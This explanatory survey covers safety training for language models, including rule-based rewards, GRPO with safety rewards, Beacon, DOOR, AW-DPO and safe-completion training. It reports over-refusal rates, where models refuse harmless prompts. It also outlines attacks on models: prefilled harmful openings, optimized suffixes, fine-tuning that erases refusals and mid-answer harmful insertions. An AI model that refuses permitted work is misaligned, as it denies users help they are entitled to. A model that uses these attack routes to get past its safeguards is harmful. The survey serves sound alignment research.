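In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI models a safety reward that depends on the type of prompt. A language model checks each answer against short statements, such as whether it refuses or criticizes the user. Separate rules specify which combinations of these statements are desirable when the model should refuse and when it should comply. The team then fitted a weight for each statement so that better answers got a higher total reward. Human evaluators judged 2.7% of the trained model's answers unsafe and found that it unnecessarily refused 3.0% of harmless prompts. A model trained on human safety labels gave no unsafe answers but refused 15.3% of harmless prompts. An earlier version of that model had refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation because its reward data had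 too few examples of refusals ranked as bad answers.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, changed the KL penalty instead of the reward. On harmful prompts, their E-DPO method compares the model in training with a reference model that has also received a reminder to follow ethical standards. If the reminder raised the reference model's refusal rate from 0.1% to 10% in the earlier KL example, a reward difference of 0.1 would give a refusal rate of 58% instead of 1.2%. The measured gain was smaller, with average attack success on HarmBench falling from 42.0% with ordinary DPO to 37.0%. A general helpfulness score also fell, from 6.8 to 6.6. Adding the reminder to harmless prompts as well made the model less safe.

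### When every sampled answer is unsafe

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular RL method for reasoning models, learns by comparing several answers to the same prompt. The model writes $G$ answers, which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer gets an advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If two of eight answers to a harmful prompt are safe and earn 1, and the other six earn 0, the safe answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the unsafe ones −0.58.

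If all eight answers are unsafe, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, even if the safety reward is multiplied by 100. If the reward also includes helpfulness, the outcome is worse. The safety term is the same for all eight answers and cancels out, so training favours the most helpful of the harmful answers.

How often this happens depends on $p$, the probability that a sampled answer is safe. If the samples are independent, all $G$ are safe with probability $p^G$ and all are unsafe with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance that a group contains both kinds is therefore

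$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Chance that one answer is safe | Chance that a group of 8 has both kinds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

The prompts on which the model most needs correcting therefore provide the least information. Groups of 64 would raise the share of groups containing a refusal to 47% at $p$ = 1%, but would require eight times as many samples. The earlier calculation, in which refusals rose from 0.1% to 96%, was for the best possible policy, and GRPO may take a very long time to reach that policy if fewer than one group in a hundred contains a refusal.

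In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on harmful prompts with a yes-or-no safety reward. In about half of the groups of eight answers, every answer was unsafe. On difficult prompts, the unsafe answers became more varied over time.

They trace the growing variety to the other terms in the objective, which are all that remains when the advantages are zero. These are a KL penalty with weight $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ and an entropy bonus with weight $\lambda_H$, which rewards the model for spreading probability over more answers. If all the answers within reach are equally unsafe, the best policy is

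$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{a}, \qquad a = \frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_H}$$

Their experiments use equal weights, so $a$ is 1/2. If the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives two unsafe answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, the new model gives them 75% and 25%. It is no safer, but its harmful answers are more varied. Without the entropy bonus, $a$ is 1 and the probabilities stay at 90% and 10%.

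A model can still improve on a prompt where every answer gets zero advantage, because training on easier prompts can also make safe answers to the hard ones more likely. Graded safety scores help too, because eight harmful answers seldom get exactly the same score. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) used a judge's estimated probability that an answer is safe as the reward. In two runs on a Llama model, this lowered attack success on HarmBench to 4.0% and 15.3%, and converting the probabilities to yes-or-no verdicts weakened the effect. The trained Llama models were less helpful than the original. Adding a helpfulness reward on harmless prompts raised Llama's general helpfulness above the original's, but a Qwen model remained less helpful than its own original version. A drawback of graded scores is that when every answer in a group is unsafe, the least harmful one gets a positive advantage, so training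 makes a harmful answer more likely.

### Supplying a safe answer

If the model almost never produces a safe answer to a prompt, the developer can provide one. *CHASE* (2026) does this after GRPO. If none of the model's sampled answers to a prompt is a refusal, another language model writes one, and the trained model learns to imitate that refusal in a round of SFT that also includes harmless examples. On these prompts, changing the balance of objectives depends on having the right data.

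Chen and colleagues' method, Beacon, adds the safe answers during RL itself. On each harmful prompt it maximizes

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

where $y^*$ is a safe reference answer of $T$ tokens, including its reasoning. The added term is ordinary SFT, and it tells the model what to write even when all the advantages are zero. The reference answers come from the training data of ThinkSafe, an earlier SFT method.

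Beacon also changes the reward. A separate reward model scores each answer for safety, usefulness and honesty. On harmful prompts only the safety score counts, so a bare refusal can get as high a reward as an answer that also offers safe help. On harmless prompts the reward is the lower of the safety score and the average of all three scores. Suppose a refusal of a harmless request scores 1.0 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.7 for honesty, while a good answer scores 0.9 on each. The refusal has the higher safety score, but its reward under Beacon is 0.6, compared with 0.9 for the good answer.

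GRPO's usual KL penalty applies to all prompts. An additional KL penalty, applied only to harmless prompts, keeps the model's behaviour on them close to what it was before safety training. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* gives some independent support for treating the two kinds of prompt separately. It reports a training run in which harmful and harmless prompts shared one KL penalty, and large changes on the harmful prompts made answers to the harmless ones less helpful.

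Finally, Beacon discards the least informative samples. It ranks the answers by advantage and pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, then drops the quarter of the pairs with the smallest differences in advantage. In a group of eight, this removes the two middle-ranked answers.

### Results on Qwen3-8B

Chen and colleagues measured attack success on three sets of harmful requests, over-refusal on the 250 harmless prompts of XSTest, and reasoning on four tests of mathematics and science.

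| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Average attack success | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 35.1% | 4.5% | 38.4% | 26.0% | 0.4% | 76.1% |
| SFT on direct refusals | 24.4% | 1.9% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 37.6% | 78.0% |
| Plain GRPO | 27.7% | 2.2% | 30.1% | 20.0% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| ThinkSafe (SFT) | 9.1% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 5.6% | 1.2% | 78.4% |
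| Beacon | 4.0% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 80.6% |

The published safety average differs from the one here because it combines the three attack success rates with over-refusal. By that measure, training on direct refusals made the model worse (from 19.6% to 23.0%), although attack success fell by almost a third. Both direct refusals and plain GRPO gave little protection against WildJailbreak's disguised requests, but GRPO caused far less over-refusal.

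ThinkSafe's result suggests that the safe answers account for much of Beacon's advantage over plain GRPO. SFT on those answers, with no RL, lowered attack success to 5.6%. Another baseline, SFT followed by GRPO, lowered it only to 16.1%, so the choice of examples or the way training uses them must matter too. Three existing methods for dealing with vanishing advantages in GRPO did no better than plain GRPO, which fits the argument that rescaling the advantages of unsafe answers doesn't teach a model what a safe answer looks like.

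The gain in reasoning is less clear. Every training method that Chen and colleagues tried on this model, even training on direct refusals, raised its score on the science test GPQA by at least 7 points. Safety training is unlikely to teach science, so part of the rise may come from something like better formatting of answers.

GPT-6 and human evaluators gave Beacon almost the same safety average as the original judge. The method worked less well on other models. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model still answered 30.9% of HarmBench requests harmfully after training. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, plain GRPO produced slightly fewer harmful answers than Beacon (18.8% against 20.9%) but refused 25.6% of XSTest prompts. XSTest's prompts are plainly worded, so Beacon's low over-refusal rates don't measure how it treats harmless requests that look like jailbreaks.

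### Which parts of the method mattered

Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with parts of the method removed. "Safe samples" is the share of sampled answers to harmful prompts that were safe.

| Version | Safety error | Over-refusal | Reasoning | Safe samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample filter only | 5.2% | 10.2% | 78.3% | 24.3% |
| Filter and safe answers | 2.4% | 14.4% | 78.9% | 49.7% |
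| Full method without the filter | 5.4% | 1.4% | 79.2% | 50.5% |
| Without safe answers | 4.7% | 1.6% | 79.5% | 50.4% |
| Without separate rewards | 2.0% | 7.8% | 80.0% | 50.3% |
| Without the extra KL penalty | 2.3% | 6.6% | 79.9% | 50.3% |
| Full method | 1.9% | 1.2% | 80.6% | 50.6% |

The separate rewards and the extra KL penalty both reduce over-refusal. With neither, adding safe answers raised over-refusal from 10.2% to 14.4%, as often happens when developers add refusals.

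The evidence for supplying safe answers is more mixed. Adding them to the filter doubled the share of safe samples, but removing them from the full method hardly changed that share and reduced safety slightly less than removing the filter did. The theory alone wouldn't predict this, because filtering can't create a safe answer in an entirely unsafe group. Beacon's graded scores may have provided enough signal for the model to improve without the supplied answers. The derivation shows that these answers are necessary when every reward in a group is identical, and identical rewards seem to be rarer with graded scores than with yes-or-no ones.

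The safety column is also hard to interpret. For the full method, it equals the published average, in which over-refusal has a weight of one quarter. In the second row, over-refusal is 14.4%, which alone would add 3.6 points to that average, but the reported figure is only 2.4%. At least one row must therefore use a different measure or contain an error.

### Explicit weights for each type of prompt

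In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the weights for each type of prompt by hand. On a harmful prompt, a safe answer earns 1.5 points. On a harmless prompt that sounds harmful, the model earns 0.5 points for being safe and another 1.0 for complying. The model therefore gains 1.5 points by refusing a harmful prompt instead of complying, and 1.0 point by complying with a harmless one instead of refusing.

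With GRPO, that difference in reward size has almost no effect, because when a group has only two possible rewards, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whether the rewards are 1.0 or 1.5 apart. The balance depends instead on how many prompts of each type the training set contains and how often their groups include both rewards. Mu and colleagues, who used a different RL method, also found that changing the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer traded safety against over-refusal.

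Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples in which it could look up safety rules before answering, then applied RL with these rewards. Average safety on five benchmarks rose from 68.9% to 97.2% after fine-tuning and 99.0% after RL. Over-refusal rose from 5.1% to 15.0% after fine-tuning, then fell to 4.3% after RL. However, the net decrease comes entirely from OR-Bench, whose larger collection also supplied the harmless training prompts. On the other four over-refusal tests, the average rose from 2.6% to 4.1%. The classifier used to score the tests belongs to the same family as the one used for the rewards, so the model may have learned some of the test classifier's biases.

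### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

Developers can also reward parts of one answer differently, and they can apply the same idea to individual tokens in SFT. On harmful prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* rewards a reasoning model for considering harmful interpretations in its reasoning, up to a cap, and separately for giving a safe final answer. The aim is for the model to work out what an ambiguous request means instead of refusing at the first sign of danger.

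The researchers combined resistance to attacks and compliance with harmless requests into one score, with a maximum of 1. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.892 when training rewarded only safe answers, 0.910 when both rewards applied to the whole response, and 0.930 when each applied only to its own part of the response. These differences are hard to interpret because the score is a quadratic mean, which can be fairly high even if a model does well on only one of the two measures. For example, a model that refused everything would score 0.71.

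## Changing which parts of an answer the safety loss covers

In SFT, the loss on an answer is a sum over its tokens:

$$-\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Every token of a refusal counts equally in this sum, but *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mainly alters the first few tokens of an answer. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment. Developers can respond by reweighting the tokens or by training on answers in which the refusal comes later.

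### Safety in the opening words

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. Qi and colleagues took the base model, which has had no safety training, started its answers with phrases like these, and let it continue. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to start a refusal, because the model already learned in pretraining how to continue one.

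Safety training does seem to affect mainly the start of a chat model's answer. On the text of harmful answers, the predictions of the chat and base models differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. Qi and colleagues also wrote the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue, which anyone running an open-weight model can do. Llama-2-7B-Chat then answered harmfully 42.1% of the time when given five such tokens and 57.0% when given 40.

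Suppose the publisher's chatbot has a 0.1% chance of beginning an answer with "In the last chapter, the detective accuses" and a 95% chance of naming the murderer once it has. It reveals the name this way in fewer than one in a thousand answers, so it passes an ordinary test. But if a prompt makes that opening likely, the chatbot will probably name the murderer, because safety training hasn't lowered the 95%. Wei and colleagues included this pressure to continue fluently under competing objectives.

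The model may still represent the answer as harmful at that point. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a simple classifier can detect harm from the model's internal activity partway through a harmful answer, most clearly when the researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The signal gets stronger as the answer gets longer.

### Why later tokens change so little

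In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trace the pattern to the size of the training signal. If the model gives the wanted token a probability of $p$, the loss pushes up that token's score in proportion to $1-p$. Suppose a base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 1%, and each later token 90% once the refusal has begun. The push is 0.99 on the first token and 0.10 on each later one.

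Lyu and colleagues prove that the training signal for later tokens fades under both SFT and DPO if the base model becomes nearly certain of each later token. In two Llama base models, however, the probabilities rose quickly and then levelled off at around 0.5, which would leave later tokens with about half the maximum signal. The proof therefore explains reduced learning on later tokens better than a complete absence of it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens also affect every later prediction, which gives them more influence on training.

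Qi and colleagues instead attribute shallow alignment partly to the training data, which they say lacks half-finished harmful answers rather than unusual prompts. Human-written SFT examples don't begin with harmful instructions and then turn to a refusal. In RL, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets no practice in recovering from one.

### Answers that start badly and recover

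Qi and colleagues filled the gap with recovery examples, in which a harmful request and the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$ lead abruptly into a refusal $r$. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The loss covers only the refusal, so the model isn't trained to write the harmful opening. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number up to 100. The other term pairs harmless instructions $x'$ with the model's own earlier answers $y'$ to preserve its normal behaviour. The safety set had only 256 requests, and $\alpha$ was 0.2.

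| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Optimized suffixes, strings that an automated search appends to a request, usually work by making a compliant opening more likely. Recovery examples helped less against these suffixes than against supplied openings, which closely resemble the training data. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%, but that test doesn't measure over-refusal.

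This method uses the ordinary SFT loss and changes only the data. The gain therefore comes from broader coverage, even though the aim was to overcome a competing objective.

Qi and colleagues also tested a change that affected only the loss. Customers who fine-tune a model can erase its refusals, and in one test six training steps on harmful examples raised harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The modified loss lets later tokens change freely but strongly restrains changes to the first five. After full fine-tuning on the same harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% under the standard loss. Only the loss differed, so it clearly caused the improvement. It protects a model's existing refusals but doesn't teach new ones. It can also slow useful learning. Llama scored 37.4% instead of 41.7% after fine-tuning on GSM8K, though Gemma's score was unaffected.

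A model trained to recover from harmful text near the beginning of an answer may still fail to recover later. Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short harmful passage partway through a refusal could turn the rest of the answer harmful. They added such cases to the training by testing several random insertions and training on the one most likely to keep the model producing harmful text. This made models more resistant to insertions, and they remained competitive at resisting attacks that supply the opening of the answer.

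### What DPO gets wrong about refusals

DPO compares a safe answer with a harmful one, so it might seem well suited to teaching refusals. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that it stops teaching them too early. (This is a different team from the one that developed MPO.) Let $\rho_s$ and $\rho_h$ be the probabilities of the safe and harmful answers, each divided by its probability under the reference model. DPO multiplies its training signal by

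$$\frac{1}{1 + (\rho_s/\rho_h)^{\beta}}$$

Both ratios start at 1, so the multiplier starts at one half. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value in their experiments, making the harmful answer 10,000 times less likely shrinks the multiplier to about 0.01, even if the safe answer is no more likely than before. For an answer of 100 tokens, each token's probability only has to fall by about 9% for this to happen.

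DPO training can even make the safe answer less likely. If the safe answer's probability falls from 1% to 0.5% while the harmful answer's falls from 10% to 0.01%, the DPO loss improves a great deal, but most of the lost probability goes to answers in neither category of the training pair. The loss does not determine whether those answers are safe. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that this can happen with any loss that depends only on the difference between two answers. When the two answers push the model's parameters in similar directions, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other. Zhao and colleagues found that, after a harmful opening, their DPO model gave refusals a lower probability than the original model did.

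### Refusing late and unlearning harmful answers

Their alternative, DOOR (Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal), trains the two behaviours separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(y_s \mid x, y_{h,<k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The term with the safe answer $y_s$ is SFT on recovery examples, as in Qi and colleagues' method. Its weight stays constant, so the model keeps learning to refuse after the harmful answer has become unlikely. The term with the harmful answer $y_h$ is negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes that answer less likely. The logistic function $\sigma$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, weakens this effect as the answer becomes rare. Reversing the SFT loss on harmful answers does not weaken in this way, and it badly damaged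 general ability in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The NPO term lowers the probability of particular answers, so the harmful information may remain in the model, although Zhao and colleagues describe the term as unlearning harmful knowledge.

A weighted version, W-DOOR, multiplies the loss on each token of the refusal by

$$w = \left(p_{\text{safe}} / p_{\text{ref}}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

Here $p_{\text{safe}}$ is the token's probability under a model already trained for safety, in practice with DPO, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the reference model. With the paper's setting of $\tau = 5$, a token that is 32 times as likely under the safer model as under the reference model gets a weight of 2, and one that is 1/32 as likely gets a weight of 0.5. After a harmful opening, words such as "cannot" get high weights because they turn the answer into a refusal, while the polite explanation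 that follows gets lower weights.

Zhao and colleagues trained on 400 harmful requests and 400 general instructions. The table includes HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday description.

| Llama-3-8B | Harmful opening supplied | Optimized suffix | Multi-turn attack | XSTest refusals | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% | 57.7% |
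| SFT with recovery examples | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% | 56.4% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 45.6% | 56.4% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 40.7% | 56.5% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 44.0% | 57.3% |

Most of the protection against supplied openings comes from the recovery examples. W-DOOR improves on the original model by 51 points, and SFT on these examples accounts for about 48 of them. The new loss matters more against optimized suffixes, where it contributes 5 of the 21 points of improvement. In a separate comparison, adding recovery examples made each training method more resistant, which supports this reading. DPO benefited less than SFT, so the choice of loss affects how much a model learns from the same examples.

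W-DOOR preserved general ability slightly better than DPO on Llama and more clearly on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, where the HellaSwag score fell from 53.6% to 50.7% with W-DOOR and to 47.8% with DPO. But the weighting raised refusals on XSTest by about 3 points in Llama compared with unweighted DOOR. Zhao and colleagues suspect the data is the cause, because a randomly chosen opening of a harmful answer may not contain anything harmful yet, so the model learns to break off after harmless text. Giving more weight to the turn to refusal would reinforce that mistake.

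The XSTest refusal rate is hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues report using 350 safe prompts, but XSTest has only 250, so some of the refusals may have been correct. The robustness figures are somewhat favourable because the search for suffixes targeted the original model, not the retrained ones. Multi-turn attacks remained a serious weakness. Llama's test had only 94 conversations, and W-DOOR resisted just seven more than DPO. A public model trained with representation rerouting, which disrupts internal activity associated with harmful answers, did much better on that test (21.3%) but worse on supplied openings (33.8%).

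### Weighting the reasoning and the answer separately

A reasoning model's output divides more naturally into reasoning and final answer than into early and late tokens. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) first tested whether ordinary refusals depend on reasoning. They switched off the early-layer attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that best predicted correct reasoning. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 41.4% to 23.8%, while its safety rate stayed above 99%. They conclude that the model refuses without understanding why a request is harmful. A more modest conclusion is that it can refuse plainly worded requests without those heads, since the harmful test prompts were easy to tell from the harmless ones, which were ordinary factual questions.

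They then fine-tuned base models on 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 general ones, adding GPT-4o's explanations of why each request was harmful or safe. About 15% of the remaining failures combined sound reasoning with an unsafe answer, or unsound reasoning with a safe answer. Standard DPO treats the whole output as one unit, so it doesn't distinguish the faulty part from the sound one.

Alignment-Weighted DPO (AW-DPO) computes a DPO loss for each part and combines them:

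$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{reasoning}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning}} + w_{\text{answer}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$$

A judge scores how harmful the reasoning and the final answer are in each output of a pair. If the two outputs' scores differ by 0.2 for the reasoning and 0.8 for the final answer, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. When the preferred output has the more harmful reasoning, the reasoning gets a negative weight, which pushes the model toward the other output's reasoning.

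| Llama-3.1-8B | Average attack success | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 38.7% |
| SFT with plain refusals | 9.2% | 60.5% |
| SFT with reasoning | 5.4% | 58.9% |
| Standard DPO, same pairs as AW-DPO | 1.8% | 57.7% |
| AW-DPO | 0.8% | 58.3% |

The averages cover SORRY-Bench requests in their original form and in 20 rewritten styles. Most of the improvement comes from safety examples, explanations, and preference pairs based on WildJailbreak's disguised requests, before the weighting is added. The last two rows differ only in the loss. Much of the gap between them comes from requests in four ciphers, on which standard DPO averaged 4.3% and AW-DPO 0.1%. Without the ciphers, the averages are about 1.2% and 1.0%, so the separate weights make little difference to most kinds of request.

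Hu and colleagues report larger gains over another DPO baseline, but that baseline was trained on different preference data. They also report that DPO reduced Mistral's MMLU score to 41.45%. The mean and standard deviation for that result are identical to those for Llama-2-7B, which suggests a copying error. They report no test for over-refusal, even though the preference stage used only harmful prompts.

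Putting an assessment before the reply may only move the critical point, not remove it. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment and a decision before it replies to the user. Training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision, and hardly at all toward the end of the reply. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply could become safer or less safe. Training also made the reply somewhat harder to corrupt, so it had some effect beyond the decision.

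### Does different training produce a sturdier refusal?

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) looked for such differences inside models. They trained three base models with SFT, with SFT on Hu and colleagues' reasoning data, and with ORPO, which trains a model to imitate the preferred answer and make it more likely relative to the rejected one. The attacks below are WildJailbreak's disguised requests, and XSTest measures over-refusal.

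| | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Over-refusal | Gemma-2-9B: attack success | Over-refusal | Qwen3-8B: attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55.5% | 6.0% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
| SFT | 47.8% | 59.6% | 44.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | 38.6% | 0.8% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 34.4% | 3.4% | 31.6% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

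Reasoning examples did far more to reduce over-refusal than to stop disguised attacks. Both versions of SFT use the same loss, so the difference comes from what the examples contain. After training on reasoning, Llama still answered 45.3% of disguised requests, a poor result for data meant to teach a deeper understanding of harm. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test AW-DPO, whose preference stage trains on WildJailbreak prompts.

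ORPO stopped the most attacks, but it was also trained on different data. The SFT runs used 16,000 general and 4,000 safety examples, while ORPO used 11,179 examples built from the safety set, which included harmful answers as well as safe ones. ORPO's lower attack success therefore can't be credited to the loss alone, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the comparison as holding the data fixed.

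To locate refusal, researchers replaced parts of a model's internal activity on harmful prompts with activity from harmless ones and measured the effect. In Llama trained with SFT, one attention head had the largest influence, and it reduced refusal. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO spread refusal fairly evenly over many components, while reasoning data produced a more uneven pattern. Under all three methods, Qwen relied mainly on its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, to refuse. The refusal directions from SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the one from reasoning data. Training on reasoning seems to build refusal differently, but these measurements don't show whether that refusal lasts further into an answer.

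Nguyen and colleagues wanted refusal to be spread over many components, adjustable without loss of general ability, and correctable by small, local edits. No method achieved all three. They tested the last two properties by steering, which means adding a refusal direction to the model's internal activity as it runs. Strong steering destroyed general ability in Llama, where the SFT version's MMLU score fell from 35.5% to zero. The results were much better in Gemma trained on reasoning, where attack success fell from 36.0% to 17.2% and MMLU stayed at about 43%. Steering Gemma's ORPO version away from refusal cut over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4% and raised attack success by less than a point. Editing a single attention head worked in neither Llama nor Gemma.

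These results cover nine trained models of similar size, so they don't establish a general rule. The three goals also partly conflict by definition, because if refusal is spread across many components, changing one of them shouldn't have much effect. Gemma's ORPO version comes fairly close to meeting all three if correction may involve whole layers instead of single heads. Its main fault is refusing almost a third of harmless XSTest prompts, which a different mix of training examples might reduce without changing the loss.

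## Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

The methods so far mostly teach a model to refuse, and differ in which refusals it sees and how much each one counts. In August 2025, when it released GPT-5, OpenAI changed what counts as a good answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe training that rewards a model for giving as much help as the company's safety policies allow, including on many requests that earlier models refused. (This is a different team from the one that studied margin-based losses.)

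### Judging the request or the answer

Refusal training teaches a model to comply fully with some requests and decline the rest, so its response depends heavily on how a request sounds. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained this way, two versions of a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance, both asking for the same information. o3 answered in full detail when the question read like an engineering exercise, but gave a one-line refusal when it sounded slightly more suspicious.

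Questions like this are called dual-use, because the answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. They are common in biology and cybersecurity, where a general explanation is usually harmless but detailed instructions can be dangerous. If a model can only answer fully or refuse, its developer has to make it either refuse whole topics or sometimes give dangerous detail to people who sound innocent.

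Safe-completion training is based on the safety of the model's answer rather than the user's request. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity accordingly. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse if the request sought, or closely resembled, advice on wrongdoing. The new policy depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier, for example through step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting or sensitive personal data. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves operate with a broad overview of well-known methods.

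Intent matters only when a user states a harmful aim, in which case the model should decline even if the information would otherwise be allowed. Anyone attempting a jailbreak can avoid this rule by not stating the aim, so the limit on detail has to be the main defense.

### Learning to reason from written policies

The first stage of training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is almost unchanged from deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for o1 and o3. Every safety prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illegal activity, with a written policy on what an answer may contain.

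1. They add the policy to the prompt and tell a reasoning model to consult it before answering.
2. The model writes out its reasoning, which refers to the policy, and then an answer.
3. Another reasoning model, which also has the policy, judges the answer, and the developers discard unsafe examples.
4. They take the policy out of the prompt and train the new model on the original prompt, the reasoning and the answer.

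Because the policy is missing from the final example, the new model has to learn what it says and apply it from memory.

In the first step of deliberative alignment, the model was instructed to either comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues replaced these two options with three. If the request is harmless, the model can answer directly. If the policy restricts the content without banning it, the model can give general guidance without operational detail, which is a safe completion in the strict sense. If no part of the request is safe to fulfil, the model declines, briefly explains why and suggests something constructive.

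### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

RL then refines this behaviour. For each sampled answer $i$, the reward is

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1 and come from reward models that are given the prompt and the final answer but not the reasoning. The safety score $s_i$ is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline or minor violations. The helpfulness score $h_i$ is high if the answer does what the user asked or helps indirectly, through a well-explained refusal or useful alternatives.

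Suppose a student asks the publisher's chatbot how the author of the last book hides the murderer from the reader. The request is dual-use because it could come from someone writing an essay or someone trying to learn the murderer's name. The table scores four possible answers with made-up numbers. The simplified refusal scheme gives 1 point for the right choice between complying and refusing, and 0 otherwise.

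| Answer | Refusal scheme, request judged acceptable | Refusal scheme, request judged forbidden | $h$ | $s$ | $h \cdot s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full analysis that names the murderer | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General account of the author's techniques | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Refusal that offers to discuss the early chapters | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

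Under the refusal scheme, the reward depends on whether the request is judged acceptable or forbidden. If it is judged acceptable, the chatbot earns full reward for naming the murderer and gains nothing by leaving the name out. If it is judged forbidden, a bare refusal earns as much as a useful one. When the reward is a product, the general account earns the most reward whatever the student's motive. If the student simply asks who the murderer is, no partial answer is useful, so the chatbot does best to refuse and offer an alternative.

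The formula lets gains in helpfulness offset some loss of safety, although Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as strict adherence to the policy. Suppose the chatbot adds a hint about the murderer's profession, which raises $h$ from 0.70 to 0.95 and lowers $s$ from 1.0 to 0.8. The reward then rises from 0.70 to 0.76. In general, extra detail increases the reward whenever it raises helpfulness by a larger factor than it lowers safety. Taking logarithms gives $\ln r = \ln h + \ln s$, which is again a sum with a fixed weight on safety, in this case 1. A developer who wanted a firmer limit could use $h \cdot s^3$, which would cut the reward for the answer with the hint to 0.49. With the published formula, a firm limit depends on a grader that gives even small violations low safety scores.

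Like other graded rewards, the safety score lets the model learn even when all its sampled answers break the policy, but in that case it also encourages the least harmful of those answers.

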